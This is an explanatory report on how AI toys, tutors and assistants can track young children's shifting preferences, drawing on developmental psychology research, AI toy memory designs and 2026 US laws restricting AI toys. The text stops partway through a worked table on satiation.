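# How AI toys, tutors and assistants can serve young children whose preferences change quickly

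## The problem of learning a preference that keeps moving

Many AI products used by young children adapt to the child. An AI toy, for example, is a physical toy that converses with a child through a language model and often keeps a memory of past conversations. Suppose a four-year-old has had one for two weeks. She has asked for train stories on most days, so the software has stored a note that she loves trains and now tends to start its stories at a station. This morning she asks for a horse story. The software can continue with trains, based on two weeks of evidence, or drop them because of one request, and the request alone isn't enough to determine which is right. AI tutors and voice assistants have the same problem with children from about 18 months to 8 years old.

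### How the products personalise

Tutors, assistants and toys adapt to a child in much the same way. The software records something the child does or says, updates a profile or a memory, and uses it to choose what comes next. A tutor mostly uses the child's answers to choose an exercise, an assistant uses requests to choose a song or a reply, and a toy uses mainly the child's speech to choose a story, a game or the next topic of conversation.

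Earlier talking toys could adapt much less. Mattel's Hello Barbie chose among more than 8,000 prerecorded lines (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, *If My Toy Could Talk*, 2026). Newer toys run on large language models similar to those in adult chatbots (*Toys that listen, talk, and play*, 2026), so they can bring up a remembered detail at any point in a conversation. Researchers at Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, tried out Grem (a plush alien), Bondu (a stuffed dinosaur) and Miko 3 (a small robot) for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). They describe toys that remember earlier conversations, use the child's name and, in some cases, build stories around the child's interests.

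Gupta and Hsu (2026), in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices*, describe one such memory in enough detail to follow. While the child is talking, the software turns each utterance into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, looks for stored notes with similar numbers, and hands the closest ones to the language model along with a short profile of the child. Once the child has been silent for a set time, the model goes back over the whole session, extracts new notes, and merges them with the old. Each note has a strength *S*, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 whenever the software retrieves the note. Its retention is

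R = e^(−t/S)

where *t* is the number of days since the last use. The software deletes notes whose retention falls below a threshold.

If the software has retrieved the train note ten times, the note's strength is 11, and it takes eleven days of disuse to fade as much as a never-retrieved horse note fades in one. The software also retrieves notes by topic, so "no trains today" could well bring up the train note and strengthen it. When a new note resembles an old one, the model decides whether to merge them, overwrite the old one or keep both, so "I don't like trains any more" might replace the train note. But a plain request for horses does not contradict the train note, so both notes would probably stay. Gupta and Hsu tested the design on children simulated by a larger language model and did not simulate the passage of time, so there is no evidence yet on how the forgetting rule works with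 a child who changes her mind.

### Choices, preferences and interests

A preference is what a child would rather have or do. Software can record a child's choices but not the preference behind them, and any single choice is only evidence of that preference. An interest is broader than a preference and is a lasting attraction to a topic or activity, such as dinosaurs or drawing. A girl with a real interest in trains can still be tired of one train story. A situational interest is a brief one set off by something in the child's surroundings, and it may or may not become a lasting one.

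Some AI toys report a child's supposed interests to parents, although different motives can produce identical logs. Common Sense Media objects that a child who asks a toy many questions about dinosaurs might be in a dinosaur phase, might have found that the toy answers them well, or might be testing what the toy knows.

The request for horses is just as ambiguous. It could be a switch, the abrupt replacement of one preference by another. It could be satiation, a temporary fall in liking after repeated exposure, in which case she will welcome trains again after a rest. It could be novelty-seeking, where the child picks horses because they are new, or a situational interest that began when she saw a pony in a field yesterday. It could also be drift, a gradual change in preference, if her liking for trains had been fading for days while the toy's steady supply of train stories hid it. Finally,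 it could reflect influence, a change in a child's preferences that the system's own behaviour causes. Two weeks of train stories may have made her keener on trains than she would otherwise have been, or sick of them sooner.

If the child is sated with trains, the software should keep the train note but not use it for a while. If her preference has switched, it should stop using the note. If she merely saw a pony, one good horse story may be all she wants.

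### Two speeds

Whether the software can keep up depends on how fast the preference changes and how fast evidence about it accumulates. Suppose a liking lasts *L* sessions and the system needs *n* sessions to gather enough evidence to act. Personalisation then fits the child for *L* − *n* sessions, or for none if *n* is at least as large as *L*. If a system needs ten sessions and the liking lasts eight, the child has moved on two sessions before the system acts. The same system is right half the time for a liking that lasts twenty sessions, and three quarters of the time for one that lasts forty. While it catches up, a system with a stale profile keeps serving the previous favourite, so it may do worse than a system with no profile.

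Ten sessions is not particularly slow for learning a preference, as a simple example shows. A child has two options, trains and horses, makes one informative choice per session, and picks her favorite 70% of the time. The software begins with even odds. Each choice of trains multiplies the odds that she prefers trains by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each choice of horses divides them by the same amount. To be 95% sure of her favorite, the software needs odds of 19 to 1. If she has chosen one option three more times than the other, the odds are only about 13 to 1, so the software has to wait for a lead of four, which gives about 30 to 1. Her favorite's lead grows by an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per session, so reaching four takes about 4/0.4 = 10 sessions.

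The result depends heavily on how noisy the choices are:

| How often she picks what she prefers | Lead for 95% confidence | Average number of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 choices | 2 or 3 |
| 70% | 4 choices | roughly 10 |
| 60% | 8 choices | roughly 40 |

A child who picks her favourite nine times in ten is easy to follow even if her favourite changes often, but one who picks it only six times in ten is nearly impossible to follow unless her preferences last for months. The calculation underestimates the difficulty, because it allows only two options and assumes that the preference stays the same while the software counts her choices. A designer can let the software act sooner with less certainty, but it will guess wrong more often.

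### Why young children are harder to follow than adults

A young child gives software less of nearly every kind of information about preferences that an adult gives a streaming service. The adult may supply hours of choices a week, can type a search, and can tell the service to stop suggesting something.

Sessions are often few and short. If the girl plays with her toy twice a week, ten sessions take five weeks, and a ten-minute session may include only one real choice. Her liking for trains could last for weeks and still end before the software has learned it.

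Children's choices are also noisy, partly because children talk to a toy to find out what it can do. Xiao and colleagues had 76 children aged 7 to 9, at five elementary schools, design AI versions of their own toys and talk with them over a two-week workshop. The children most often asked who the toy was and what it knew, and they also tested its abilities and memory. A program that counted topics in those conversations would count test questions along with things the children liked. When a toy did not behave as expected, children usually corrected it, persisted or tested it again, and few went back to change the settings. A child's corrections are therefore more likely to appear in conversation than on a settings page. These children were older and working on a classroom task. Younger children at home may test their toys less, but their talk is probably still a noisy record of what they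 like.

These toys also depend on voice, but an 18-month-old has few words and a four-year-old's pronunciation is still developing. Common Sense Media's researchers found that the toys struggled with background noise, reacted to sounds that were not speech, or needed several repetitions. In one exchange, a tester named Eminem's "Houdini" as a favourite song, and Miko 3 played "Mary Had a Little Lamb", then resumed it each time the tester pressed stop. If software logs an exchange like that as a request for a nursery rhyme, later statistical analysis cannot recover what the child wanted.

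It can also be unclear whose preference the record contains, because parents set up the account and often join in the play. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) reports on a University of Cambridge study that watched 14 young children and their parents with Gabbo, a conversational toy made by Curio, which also makes Grem. The toy could not always tell parent from child. If a father suggests a train story to start the play, the toy may therefore record trains as his daughter's interest. Parents are the obvious people to correct such a profile, but they need an accurate view of it. The highlights in the Bondu and Grem parent apps did not reflect the range of topics that Common Sense Media's testers had discussed.

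### Where the products stand in late 2026

Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) presents a survey of US parents with children up to age 8, in which nearly half had bought an AI toy or considered it. Klein's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) puts the figure at 49% of 1,004 parents, including 15% who had already bought one and another 10% who definitely planned to. The 15% is the better guide to actual use, since about half of the larger group had neither bought a toy nor firmly decided to. Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children of 5 and under, and urges caution from 6 to 12.

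Tutors and assistants reach more families. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) summarises an earlier survey in which 29% of parents of children aged 8 or younger said their child had used AI for school-related learning. About six in ten parents of 2- to 8-year-olds say their child talks to a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, according to Brookings' *Generation AI starts early*.

The law on AI toys has changed quickly. California Governor Gavin Newsom approved Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026. Until 1 January 2031, the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. On 24 November, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban covering toys marketed to children 12 and under, Hughes (2026) reports in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to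 amend the general business law* (2026), the ban takes effect on the ninetieth day after the bill becomes law, in February 2027, after the holiday season. Penalties run up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

New York's ban depends partly on personalisation. It applies to toys that contain an "AI companion", which the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) describes as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things together: retaining past interactions and user preferences to personalise the exchange, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. On a plain reading, the ban would not cover a toy that stored nothing about the child. TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Hochul's office describing the law more broadly, as covering toys with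 embedded AI chatbots. California's definition also requires that the chatbot be able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, and it exempts stand-alone voice assistants that do not sustain one. Both laws concern toys, so they appear not to cover a tutoring app on a tablet.

Supporters of the bans want time. Testers had found toys that talked about sex or told children where to find matches. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, describes California's moratorium as a pause for lawmakers to write safety rules before a new class of product reaches children. Padilla, who wrote the bill, told CapRadio in *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) that developers and child-safety advocates would also use the time.

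Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, answers that a sales ban removes the conditions for gathering evidence. An afternoon in a laboratory can show how a child responds to a toy that day, but not the effects of a year of ordinary use. Hinduja adds that a ban treats careful and careless companies alike, and points to Kumma, an AI teddy bear that its maker withdrew, audited and repaired within weeks of bad publicity. He wrote before the bill passed, when it still covered toys for children under 18, but his argument does not depend on the age limit.

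The research objection has some force for changing preferences, because researchers can't watch one preference replace another in a single play session. They need to observe repeated use at home over weeks or months. But sales have not yet produced that research. Spichak gives an estimate of 22 million AI toys sold worldwide in 2025, and reports that the Cambridge team found seven earlier studies of such toys and early development, all published between 2019 and 2022. Long home studies need researchers and funding, and they remain possible in the many places where the toys are still sold.

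## How long young children's preferences last

Researchers studying AI toys have not yet measured how fast young children's preferences change, but psychologists were retesting children's choices and asking parents about their children's interests long before such toys existed.

How stable young children's preferences appear depends on the timescale. A very young child may reverse a choice within a minute, but rankings of favourite toys and snacks often hold for days or weeks. A four-year-old's main topic of interest lasts most of a year on average.

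### Picks within a session

Infants' preferences are the least consistent. *Stability of infants' preference for prosocial others* (Nighbor, Kohn and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 20 infants aged 5 to 16 months. The infants watched a puppet show in which one elephant helped a duck open a box and another slammed the lid shut. An experimenter then offered each infant a choice of elephant to play with, varying which elephant was on which side, until the infant had chosen five times. Thirteen infants reached for the helper first. Only 5 of those 13 reached for it again on the next trial, slightly fewer than expected by chance, and no infant chose it all five times.

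Some infants may have been choosing a side rather than a puppet. Nine of the 20 reached to the same side at least four times out of five, but chance would produce seven or eight such infants, so this is weak evidence of a side preference. Cruz-Khalili, Bettencourt and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Repeated Within-Subject Measures to Assess Infants’ Preference for Similar Others*, found a clearer pattern with two lamb puppets. In one of their experiments, 15 of 20 infants chose the same side at least four times out of five, and in the other, 18 of 24 did. Only 6 of those 24 chose the same puppet that often.

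This is a hard test of whether infants have stable preferences. The puppets in each pair looked identical apart from their shirts, and the infants had met them only minutes earlier, so they may not have preferred either one. Earlier research that Cruz-Khalili and colleagues cite found that infants repeated the same reach when two objects were identical, but not when one of them stood out.

Toddlers choosing food were somewhat steadier, though one pick at this age is still a poor guide to the next. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamlin and Wynn in which 48 toddlers, averaging 16 months old, chose four times between a bowl of red Cheerios and a bowl of purple ones. Fourteen toddlers took the same colour every time, and another 14 took each colour twice. If all 48 had picked at random, about 6 would have stuck to one colour and about 18 would have split their picks evenly,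 so some of them probably did prefer a colour. But Nighbor and colleagues point out that Hamlin and Wynn did not report switching the bowls between sides, so a habit of reaching to one side could also explain the extra consistency.

Older children choosing among things they know give more consistent answers. Behaviour analysts use children's favourite items as rewards in therapy. They identify these items with a preference assessment, in which they offer a child several items and rank them by what the child picks or uses. *An Evaluation of Preference Stability Within MSWO Preference Assessments in Children* (Melanson, 2021) analysed a version in which the experimenter lays out eight items and asks the child to pick one. The child plays with the chosen toy for 30 seconds or eats the chosen snack, and the experimenter repeats this with the remaining items until none is left. The order of the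 picks is the ranking for that round, and the child completes five rounds.

Melanson compared each round with the next using Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is 1 when two rankings match exactly, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. For eight items,

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 84

where *d* is the number of places an item moves between the two rounds. Melanson called two rounds stable if ρ was at least 0.6, and a child's pattern stable if at least three of the four comparisons between consecutive rounds passed. Ten of 13 autistic children aged 2 to 5 met that standard, while one child passed none of the four comparisons.

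The result may look stronger than it is, because the analysis excluded children who failed to pick within 30 seconds or did not finish every round. *An evaluation of preference stability within MSWO preference assessments for children* (Melanson, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), a later and larger analysis, examined 40 assessments of 17 autistic children and found a stable pattern in 24 of the assessments (60%). *Effects of Presentations of Assessment Rounds on Preference Stability*, a thesis on autistic children aged 3 to 5, found that consistency varied between children whether the items were all food or all toys, so the kind of item may matter less than the child.

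A child's favourite can also change while the overall ranking stays stable. Suppose a child picks a ball first in one round and sixth in the next, while the other items keep their order. The ball moves down five places and five other items each move up one, so the sum of d² is 25 + 5 = 30 and ρ is about 0.64. The two rounds count as stable, but a system that kept offering the ball first would be offering the child's sixth choice. Within a single sitting, satiation could easily cause such a fall, and the child might pick the ball first again the next day.

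### Favourite items over days and weeks

In *Stability of daily preference across multiple individuals*, Kelley, Shillingsburg and Bowen (2016) had 21 children in an intensive early therapy programme choose between pairs of items on ten consecutive days of treatment, according to Melanson's summary. For 16 of them, the correlation between assessments averaged more than 0.58, the study's threshold for stability, so for most of the children one day's ranking was a fair guide to the next day's. Melanson objects that a sudden shift may not show up in an average. If each day is compared with the next, a child whose rankings match perfectly for five days, change completely overnight and then match for another five could still have a high average.

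Melanson also describes a similar study by Hanley and colleagues, who tested ten adults with developmental delays over 25 days. Seven passed the same threshold for stability. The samples are too small for a close comparison, but there is no sign in them that children's favourite items change faster than adults' do.

*A systematic review of research on stability of preference assessment outcomes* (MacNaul et al., 2021) covered 20 studies that repeated an assessment at least 24 hours later. Preferences were most stable when the gap was 8 to 30 days. If preferences changed only because time passed, they should have been most stable over a gap of a day or two. The studies with different gaps may have tested different people and items, or frequent testing may have made people tired of the items. The review also found more stability when people chose between two items at a time than with other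 formats, so some of the apparent change in preferences may come from how researchers measure them.

The rate at which a correlation shrinks gives the half-life of a preference, the number of sessions after which the correlation between a past preference and the present one has fallen by half. Butler and Graff (2021), in *Stability of Preference and Reinforcing Efficacy*, provide figures for a worked example. They retested four people with developmental disabilities every month for a year. From one month to the next, the rankings correlated at 0.79 on average for food and 0.66 for leisure items. If the correlation for leisure items shrank by the same factor every month, it would reach one half after

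ln 0.5 / ln 0.66 ≈ 1.7 months

At two sessions a week that is about 14 sessions. The same calculation for food gives 2.9 months, or about 25 sessions.

These half-lives are probably too short, because a correlation below 1 reflects inconsistent picks as well as real change. Suppose a second test on the same day would have given a correlation of only 0.8 for leisure items. Real change would then multiply the correlation by 0.66/0.8 = 0.825 each month, and the half-life would be 3.6 months instead of 1.7. Without a same-day test, designers will mistake noise for change and make the software discard old preferences too quickly.

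Butler and Graff's participants were 16 to 21 years old, so the example shows how to do the calculation, but its result shouldn't be used as the forgetting rate of a toy for four-year-olds. Their longer comparisons suggest that preferences that are stable over one month may not be stable over a few months. Melanson reports that 75% of the month-to-month comparisons counted as stable, but only 41% of those over more than two months did.

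Nearly all of this evidence comes from autistic or disabled participants, and it is hard to predict how that biases the results. Unusually persistent interests are a diagnostic feature of autism, so autistic children's rankings could be steadier than other children's. But Melanson suggests that some children's rankings vary because they have not yet learned to scan a row of items and compare them, which would make their preferences look less steady than they are.

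Few studies have retested other children's preferences. *Do children really eat what they like* describes a lack of research on whether children's food ratings and the amounts they eat stay consistent between sessions. In its two identical sessions, 61 children aged 4 to 6 rated seven foods and two drinks before consuming them. Their ratings correlated with how much they consumed for four of the nine items: potato chips, grapes, cherry tomatoes and fruit punch.

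The findings may also not apply to AI toys because the researchers tested snacks, objects and social attention, whereas a talking toy mostly chooses stories, games and topics of conversation. Children's favourite stories might change faster than their favourite objects because a story loses its surprises after one telling, although many young children demand the same story night after night.

### Topics over months

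DeLoache, Simcock and Macari (2007), in *Planes, trains, automobiles--and tea sets*, surveyed and interviewed 177 parents and found that nearly a third of young children had an extremely intense interest in a particular category of objects or activities. These interests were much more common in boys than in girls. Measuring how long they last, rather than how many children have them, requires following the same children over time.

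In *The development of conceptual interests in young children*, Alexander, Johnson and colleagues (2008) tracked the interests of 215 children for two years, starting shortly after their fourth birthdays. They questioned a parent of each child every two months, 13 times in all. Each time, the parent said whether the child's interests were focused, staying the same for an extended period such as a month, or were varied and changed often. Parents who described a focused interest then named its topic.

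The interest that each parent mentioned most often lasted 11 months on average. Children had about four interests each over the two years, though 7% had only one and 5% had eight or more. About a fifth of the parents reported a focused interest every time they were asked, while 6% hardly ever did.

The 11-month figure is for a child's main interest, and the others were probably much shorter. Parents reported a focused interest in about 9 of 13 interviews (69%). The main interest accounted for 5.5 of those, leaving 3.5 for the child's other three interests, or slightly more than one interview each. So a typical child in the study had one interest that lasted most of a year and a few that lasted perhaps two months each. This assumes that parents named one topic per interview. If they sometimes named several, the lesser interests lasted longer.

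Even this estimate leaves out the shortest fads. When interviews are two months apart, a one-month craze has a 50% chance of starting and ending between them, and a two-week craze has a 75% chance. The question also screened out short interests, but it's uncertain which standard parents had in mind. Alexander and colleagues give the threshold as one month, while *Factors associated with the early emergence of intense interests within conceptual domains* (Johnson, Alexander and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the same children's first four months, gives it as "more than a week". By either standard, a child who loved five things for four days each would have no focused interest.

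In about three in ten interviews, parents did not report a focused interest. The worry about fast-changing preferences is most justified in these periods, but the study has no durations for them. The study also recorded only part of some very long interests, because they began before the first interview or continued after the last. The average of 11 months may therefore understate how long a main interest lasts, and it provides little information about the fads around it.

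Alexander and colleagues paid special attention to conceptual interests, in which a child collects facts about a category such as dinosaurs, airplanes or horses. Of the 103 children who had one at some point, 45 had it at only one or two interviews, 18 kept it longer but for less than a year, and 40 kept it for at least a year. So 39% of the 103 children reached a year, compared with 69% of the 58 whose interest lasted past two interviews. The numbers are small and cover one kind of interest, but they suggest that an interest that has already lasted a while is more likely to continue. If the girl has liked trains for six months, software should be slower to drop them than if she started liking them last week.

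Starting school seems to disrupt conceptual interests. The share of interviews that reported one fell modestly, by about four percentage points, in the second year of the study, when no other kind of interest declined significantly. Alexander and colleagues suggest that a teacher has less time than a parent to answer questions about one topic, and that children may suppress an interest their classmates don't share. A five-year-old who stops mentioning dinosaurs may therefore still like them.

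All of these durations come from parents, most of them white Americans with college degrees. Johnson and colleagues did not ask the children, partly because they expected four-year-olds to have trouble judging whether their interests had changed. Parents see far more of a child than a researcher does, but they can be slow to notice that an interest has faded. A father who has bought many dinosaur books may still describe his son as a dinosaur fan for some time after the boy has stopped picking them up.

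The children's own knowledge partly supports their parents' reports. Johnson and colleagues visited the homes of 42 children who had kept the same conceptual interest through the first three interviews, most often in dinosaurs. They asked each child to name as many kinds of dinosaur, truck or other favourite as possible, and then to describe them. The children named nearly 11 kinds on average and gave about four facts for each one they described. Four-year-olds are unlikely to know that much about a topic that interests only their parents. However, these children were the most committed fifth of the sample, and the visits tested knowledge, which children may keep after they lose interest in a topic.

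### How a brief interest becomes a lasting one

Psychologists often describe the growth of an interest with a four-phase model that Hidi and Renninger published in 2006. Madhavan and Mani (2025), in *Children’s individual interests are sustained across development and predict later vocabulary development*, summarise it, and the girl who asked for a horse story can illustrate it:

1. **Triggered situational interest.** She sees a pony in a field, and it catches her attention because it is new to her.
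2. **Maintained situational interest.** Over the following days she keeps returning to horses, beyond the first moment of excitement.
3. **Emerging individual interest.** After repeated contact she knows something about horses, and her own motivation, more than any feature of the pony, keeps her coming back.
4. **Well-developed individual interest.** She knows a great deal about horses and enjoys them more as a result.

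The phases come in order but have no fixed length, and a situational interest may never become an individual one. The model fits Alexander and colleagues' finding that some conceptual interests faded early while others lasted a year. A girl in the first phase and a girl in the fourth can ask for the same horse story in the same words, but they differ in how much they know about horses and whether they bring them up unprompted.

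How long an interest lasts depends partly on the child's household. In Johnson and colleagues' study, children with more time for free play were more likely to keep a conceptual interest, but only in families that highly valued communication. Preschoolers who can't yet read depend on other people to learn more about dinosaurs, so a child might lose interest sooner in a home where nobody answers their questions.

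Researchers disagree about whether young children reach the later phases. Alexander and colleagues cite Krapp's view that individual interests are not well established until shortly before adolescence, and Renninger's view that they can emerge in early childhood. They side with Renninger because many parents in their study described interests that had lasted a long time and dominated the child's play. An interest that lasts a year is worth having a toy learn, whichever phase it belongs to.

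Madhavan and Mani looked for lasting interests in much younger children. They tested 67 children in Germany at about 18 months and again at about 24 months. Parents used a seven-point scale to rate each child's curiosity, enjoyment, questions and time spent with six broad categories (animals, body parts, clothing, food, furniture and vehicles). In the laboratory, an eye tracker measured how much the child's pupils widened when a scrambled picture gave way to a recognisable object. The researchers took this widening as a sign of arousal and possible interest.

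The parents' ratings at one visit predicted their ratings at the next, and also how many words the child later knew in each category. The link between ratings was clear but modest. In the fitted model, a rating about 1.5 points higher at 18 months went with one about half a point higher six months later. The categories were so broad that a toddler's interest could have shifted from cows to ducks without changing the rating for animals.

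However, a child's pupil response to a category at 18 months predicted neither the response at 24 months nor the parent's later rating. One possible reason is that pupils react to situational interest, which usually doesn't last six months. Another is that the measure is unreliable, since each child saw only four pictures per category and the pictures were different at the second visit. Madhavan and Mani are cautious about the measure, and the lack of a correlation is only weak evidence that the children's interests had changed.

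Parents' ratings can make interests seem to last longer than they do. A parent who rates a child's interests again usually remembers what they believed six months earlier, and may still believe the child loves cars after the child has lost interest. Madhavan and Mani found in earlier research that children paid more attention to picture books on topics their parents had rated as interesting. This suggests that parents know their children's current interests, but it is weaker evidence that they can tell when an interest has ended.

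### From months to sessions

For a product, the length of an interest is best counted in sessions. Suppose again that a system needs ten sessions to learn a liking and that the child plays twice a week. An 11-month interest spans about 95 sessions, and the system can act on it in nearly 90% of them. A two-month interest spans about 17 sessions, and the system can act on it in roughly the last 40%. A one-month fad ends after 8 or 9 sessions, before the system has learned it. If the child played every day, the same fad would span 30 sessions, and the system could act on it in the last two thirds.

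Many young children's main interests therefore last long enough for software to keep up with them, but their fads probably don't. Favourite items within a lasting interest may also change too quickly, though there is least evidence about these. A child can like trains for a year and go through a dozen favourite train stories in that time. None of these studies followed single picks, favourite items and topics in the same children, so nobody yet knows how often that happens. The timescales in the table below also differ because the studies used different participants and methods.

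| Timescale | What changes | How fast | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes | Picks between two similar things | Infants' repeat picks are close to chance; some toddlers stick to one food | Direct observation, but small samples, mostly under 18 months, and weak reasons to prefer either option |
| One sitting | Ranking of eight familiar toys or snacks | Stable from round to round in 24 of 40 assessments | Direct observation of 17 autistic children; satiation may explain some of the changes |
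| Days to a month | Ranking of favourite items | Fairly stable over ten days for 16 of 21 children; often stable at gaps of 8 to 30 days | Repeated direct tests, but almost entirely with autistic or disabled participants |
| One month to a year | Ranking of favourite items | Month-to-month correlation of 0.79 for food and 0.66 for leisure items; less stable beyond two months | Very weak for young children: four people aged 16 to 21 |
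| Days to about two months | Fads and lesser interests | Perhaps two months for lesser interests; unknown for shorter fads | Weak: a rough estimate from parents' reports that miss most short fads |
| Six months, from age 18 to 24 months | Interest in broad categories such as animals | Modest persistence in parents' ratings, none in pupil responses | Moderate: 67 children, but the same parents rated them twice and the pupil measure may be unreliable |
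| Months to years, from age 4 to 6 | A child's main topic of interest | 11 months on average, from a few months to the full two years | The best available on duration: more than 200 children over two years, though only through parents |

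## Finding out what a child wants now

The girl with the train stories has just asked for a horse, even though a four-year-old's main interest may last most of a year. When a child picks something other than yesterday's favourite, her preference may have changed, or she may be drawn to something new, tired of the favourite, or choosing at random. Which of these is true affects what she will pick later, once the novelty has worn off and she has had a break from the favourite.

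A child who picks her favourite 70% of the time picks something else in about three sessions out of ten, perhaps because she was distracted or the software misheard her. Over ten sessions, the odds are about even that this will happen twice in a row at least once, which would look like a trend even though her preference hadn't changed. A rule that drops a favourite after two misses in a row would therefore wrongly discard about half of these favourites within ten sessions.

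### The pull of new things

Preschoolers pick new things much more often than adults do, sometimes when they have nothing to gain. Gao and Sloutsky (2025), in *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner*, tested this with a computer game in which players collected gold coins by choosing among coloured squares, each paired with a cartoon animal. Their first experiment had 30 four-year-olds, 32 five- to six-year-olds and 32 adults. For 30 turns there were three squares, one that paid about 20 coins, one that paid anything from 0 to 22, and one that paid about 2. The screen showed the coins before each pick. The four-year-olds took the best-paying square 58% of the time, compared with 33% for random picking, so they evidently understood the game and cared about the coins.

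For the next 30 turns, the game hid the coins and the animals and added a fourth square that had a new colour every time. The fourth square gave about 11 coins on average, roughly half as many as the best square. Four-year-olds picked the fourth square 58% of the time and the best square only 18%. Five- to six-year-olds picked them 48% and 30% of the time, and adults 16% and 74%.

But the children may reasonably have wanted to find out what the new option held, since its square was an unfamiliar colour, could have held any number of coins and always came with a different animal. The second experiment, with 30 four-year-olds, 30 five- to six-year-olds and 34 adults, removed that reason. The always-new option now kept the same coloured square, and only its animal changed. It gave about 2 coins, as few as the worst of the other options. For the first 30 turns, the screen showed every animal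 and how many coins each option gave, so players could learn nothing by picking the new animal. For the last 30 turns, the screen hid both, but players could still tell from the square's colour and position where a new animal would be.

| Age group | Always-new option, animal visible | Best-paying option, animal visible | Always-new option, animal hidden | Best-paying option, animal hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
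| 4 years | 42% | 33% | 21% | 43% |
| 5 to 6 years | 18% | 59% | 15% | 58% |
| Adults | 7% | 77% | 2% | 89% |

Random picking among four options would give 25%, so the four-year-olds chose a nearly worthless option much more often than chance when they could see the new animal, and slightly less often than chance when they could only expect it. Gao and Sloutsky also checked which simple strategy best matched each player's picks. With the animals visible, 14 of the 30 four-year-olds mostly followed novelty, but only 3 of those 14 still did so once the animals were hidden. Of the 11 who mostly followed the coins, 8 kept doing so.

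Gao and Sloutsky conclude that a new sight captures a four-year-old's attention and that she has trouble pulling away from it. Most of the children who had been collecting new animals stopped in the second half, even though the game still revealed the animal after every pick. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that they liked new animals more than coins. Boredom is harder to rule out, because the hidden phase always came second, and after 30 turns some children may have had enough of new animals. The researchers did not track eye movements, so the role of attention is an inference.

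The most important finding for a designer is that the effect depended on seeing the new thing. A tablet app that shows a bright new picture beside the old favourite resembles the first half of this experiment, and a four-year-old's tap on the picture is weak evidence that she wants what it opens. A spoken choice between trains and horses is probably closer to the second half, because she has nothing new to look at.

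Children also turn to things they expect to get better at. In Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, 102 children of about four played hide-and-seek on a touchscreen, and the researchers analysed data from 87 of them. A child chose one of three characters to hide behind a long hedge, then tapped where she thought it was, and the character appeared in its real position. Each character usually hid near one spot but switched to a new spot from time to time. The children won nothing for good guesses and could change characters whenever they liked.

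The distance between the guess and the character is the prediction error. Learning progress is how much that error shrinks from one turn to the next:

learning progress = previous error − current error

Progress is the drop in a child's error from one try to the next, so a child who misses by 10 centimetres and then by 4 has made 6 centimetres of progress. When the children changed characters, they tended to choose the one they had played with less, and also the one for which a statistical model predicted more progress. The size of the expected error had no detectable effect on their choice.

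The children's decisions to leave a character varied more. Children whose guesses were improving tended to leave when their progress slowed, whereas those who were not improving tended to stay with familiar characters. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how learning progress affected this second group. Poli and colleagues also excluded 15 children who had not played at least ten turns with every character, some of whom may have found a favourite and stuck to it. The sample may therefore overstate how much four-year-olds explore.

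A tutor already records errors, so it can use this finding. A boy who stops choosing a counting game may still be interested in numbers. If his errors had fallen to almost none, he has probably mastered the game, and a harder version may bring him back. If they had stayed high, he was probably stuck.

Preschoolers can also choose unfamiliar things for sensible reasons. Lapidow and Bonawitz (2023), in *What's in the Box*, offered children aged 4 to 5 an open box with marbles in view or a closed box with an unknown number. They varied what the children knew about the closed boxes, how many marbles those boxes held on average, and whether opening one would help with later choices. All three affected how often children took the closed box. A child who asks for her first horse story may likewise be finding out whether horse stories are any good, and until she has heard one, her request is weak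 evidence of how much she likes them.

*Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (Colantonio, Bass and colleagues, 2025) combined five studies of 432 children aged 3 to 11 who freely explored toys, envelopes of small objects, or science facts. The analysis tracked whether each child stayed with the same thing, switched or stopped at each action. Younger children persisted more and older ones varied more, most consistently with new toys. Gao and Sloutsky's coin game, which seemed to show the opposite, forced a fresh choice every turn, while a child who is already playing with something can carry on. So a preschooler may tap the newest picture on a menu and then play with one thing for a long time. Her play after the tap is probably better evidence of what she wants than the tap itself.

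### Tiring of a favourite

Satiation has a simple mathematical model, from Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*. The name comes from the bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser learns only by trying them. In the ordinary version, an option's average payoff stays the same. In this one, it falls each time the chooser takes the option and climbs back while the option rests. For a single option, such as train stories, the model has two equations:

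s(t) = γ × [s(t − 1) + u(t − 1)]

enjoyment(t) = b − λ × s(t)

Here *s* is the child's satiation with trains at session *t*, and *u* is 1 if she had a train story in the previous session and 0 if not. The retention factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that carries over to the next session. Her enjoyment at zero satiation is *b*, and λ is how strongly satiation reduces it. Liu and colleagues add random noise to the satiation, but the run below omits this noise.

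In this invented example, a fresh train story is worth 10 to the girl and a fresh horse story 7.5, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 4 for both. The toy tells four train stories, then she asks for a horse story, and the toy tells only horse stories from then on.

| Session | Story told | Satiation with trains | Value of a train story | Value of a horse story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train | 0 | 10 | 7.5 |
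| 2 | Train | 0.50 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 3 | Train | 0.75 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 4 | Train | 0.88 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | Horse | 0.94 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 6 | Horse | 0.47 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| 7 | Horse | 0.23 | 9.1 | 4.5 |

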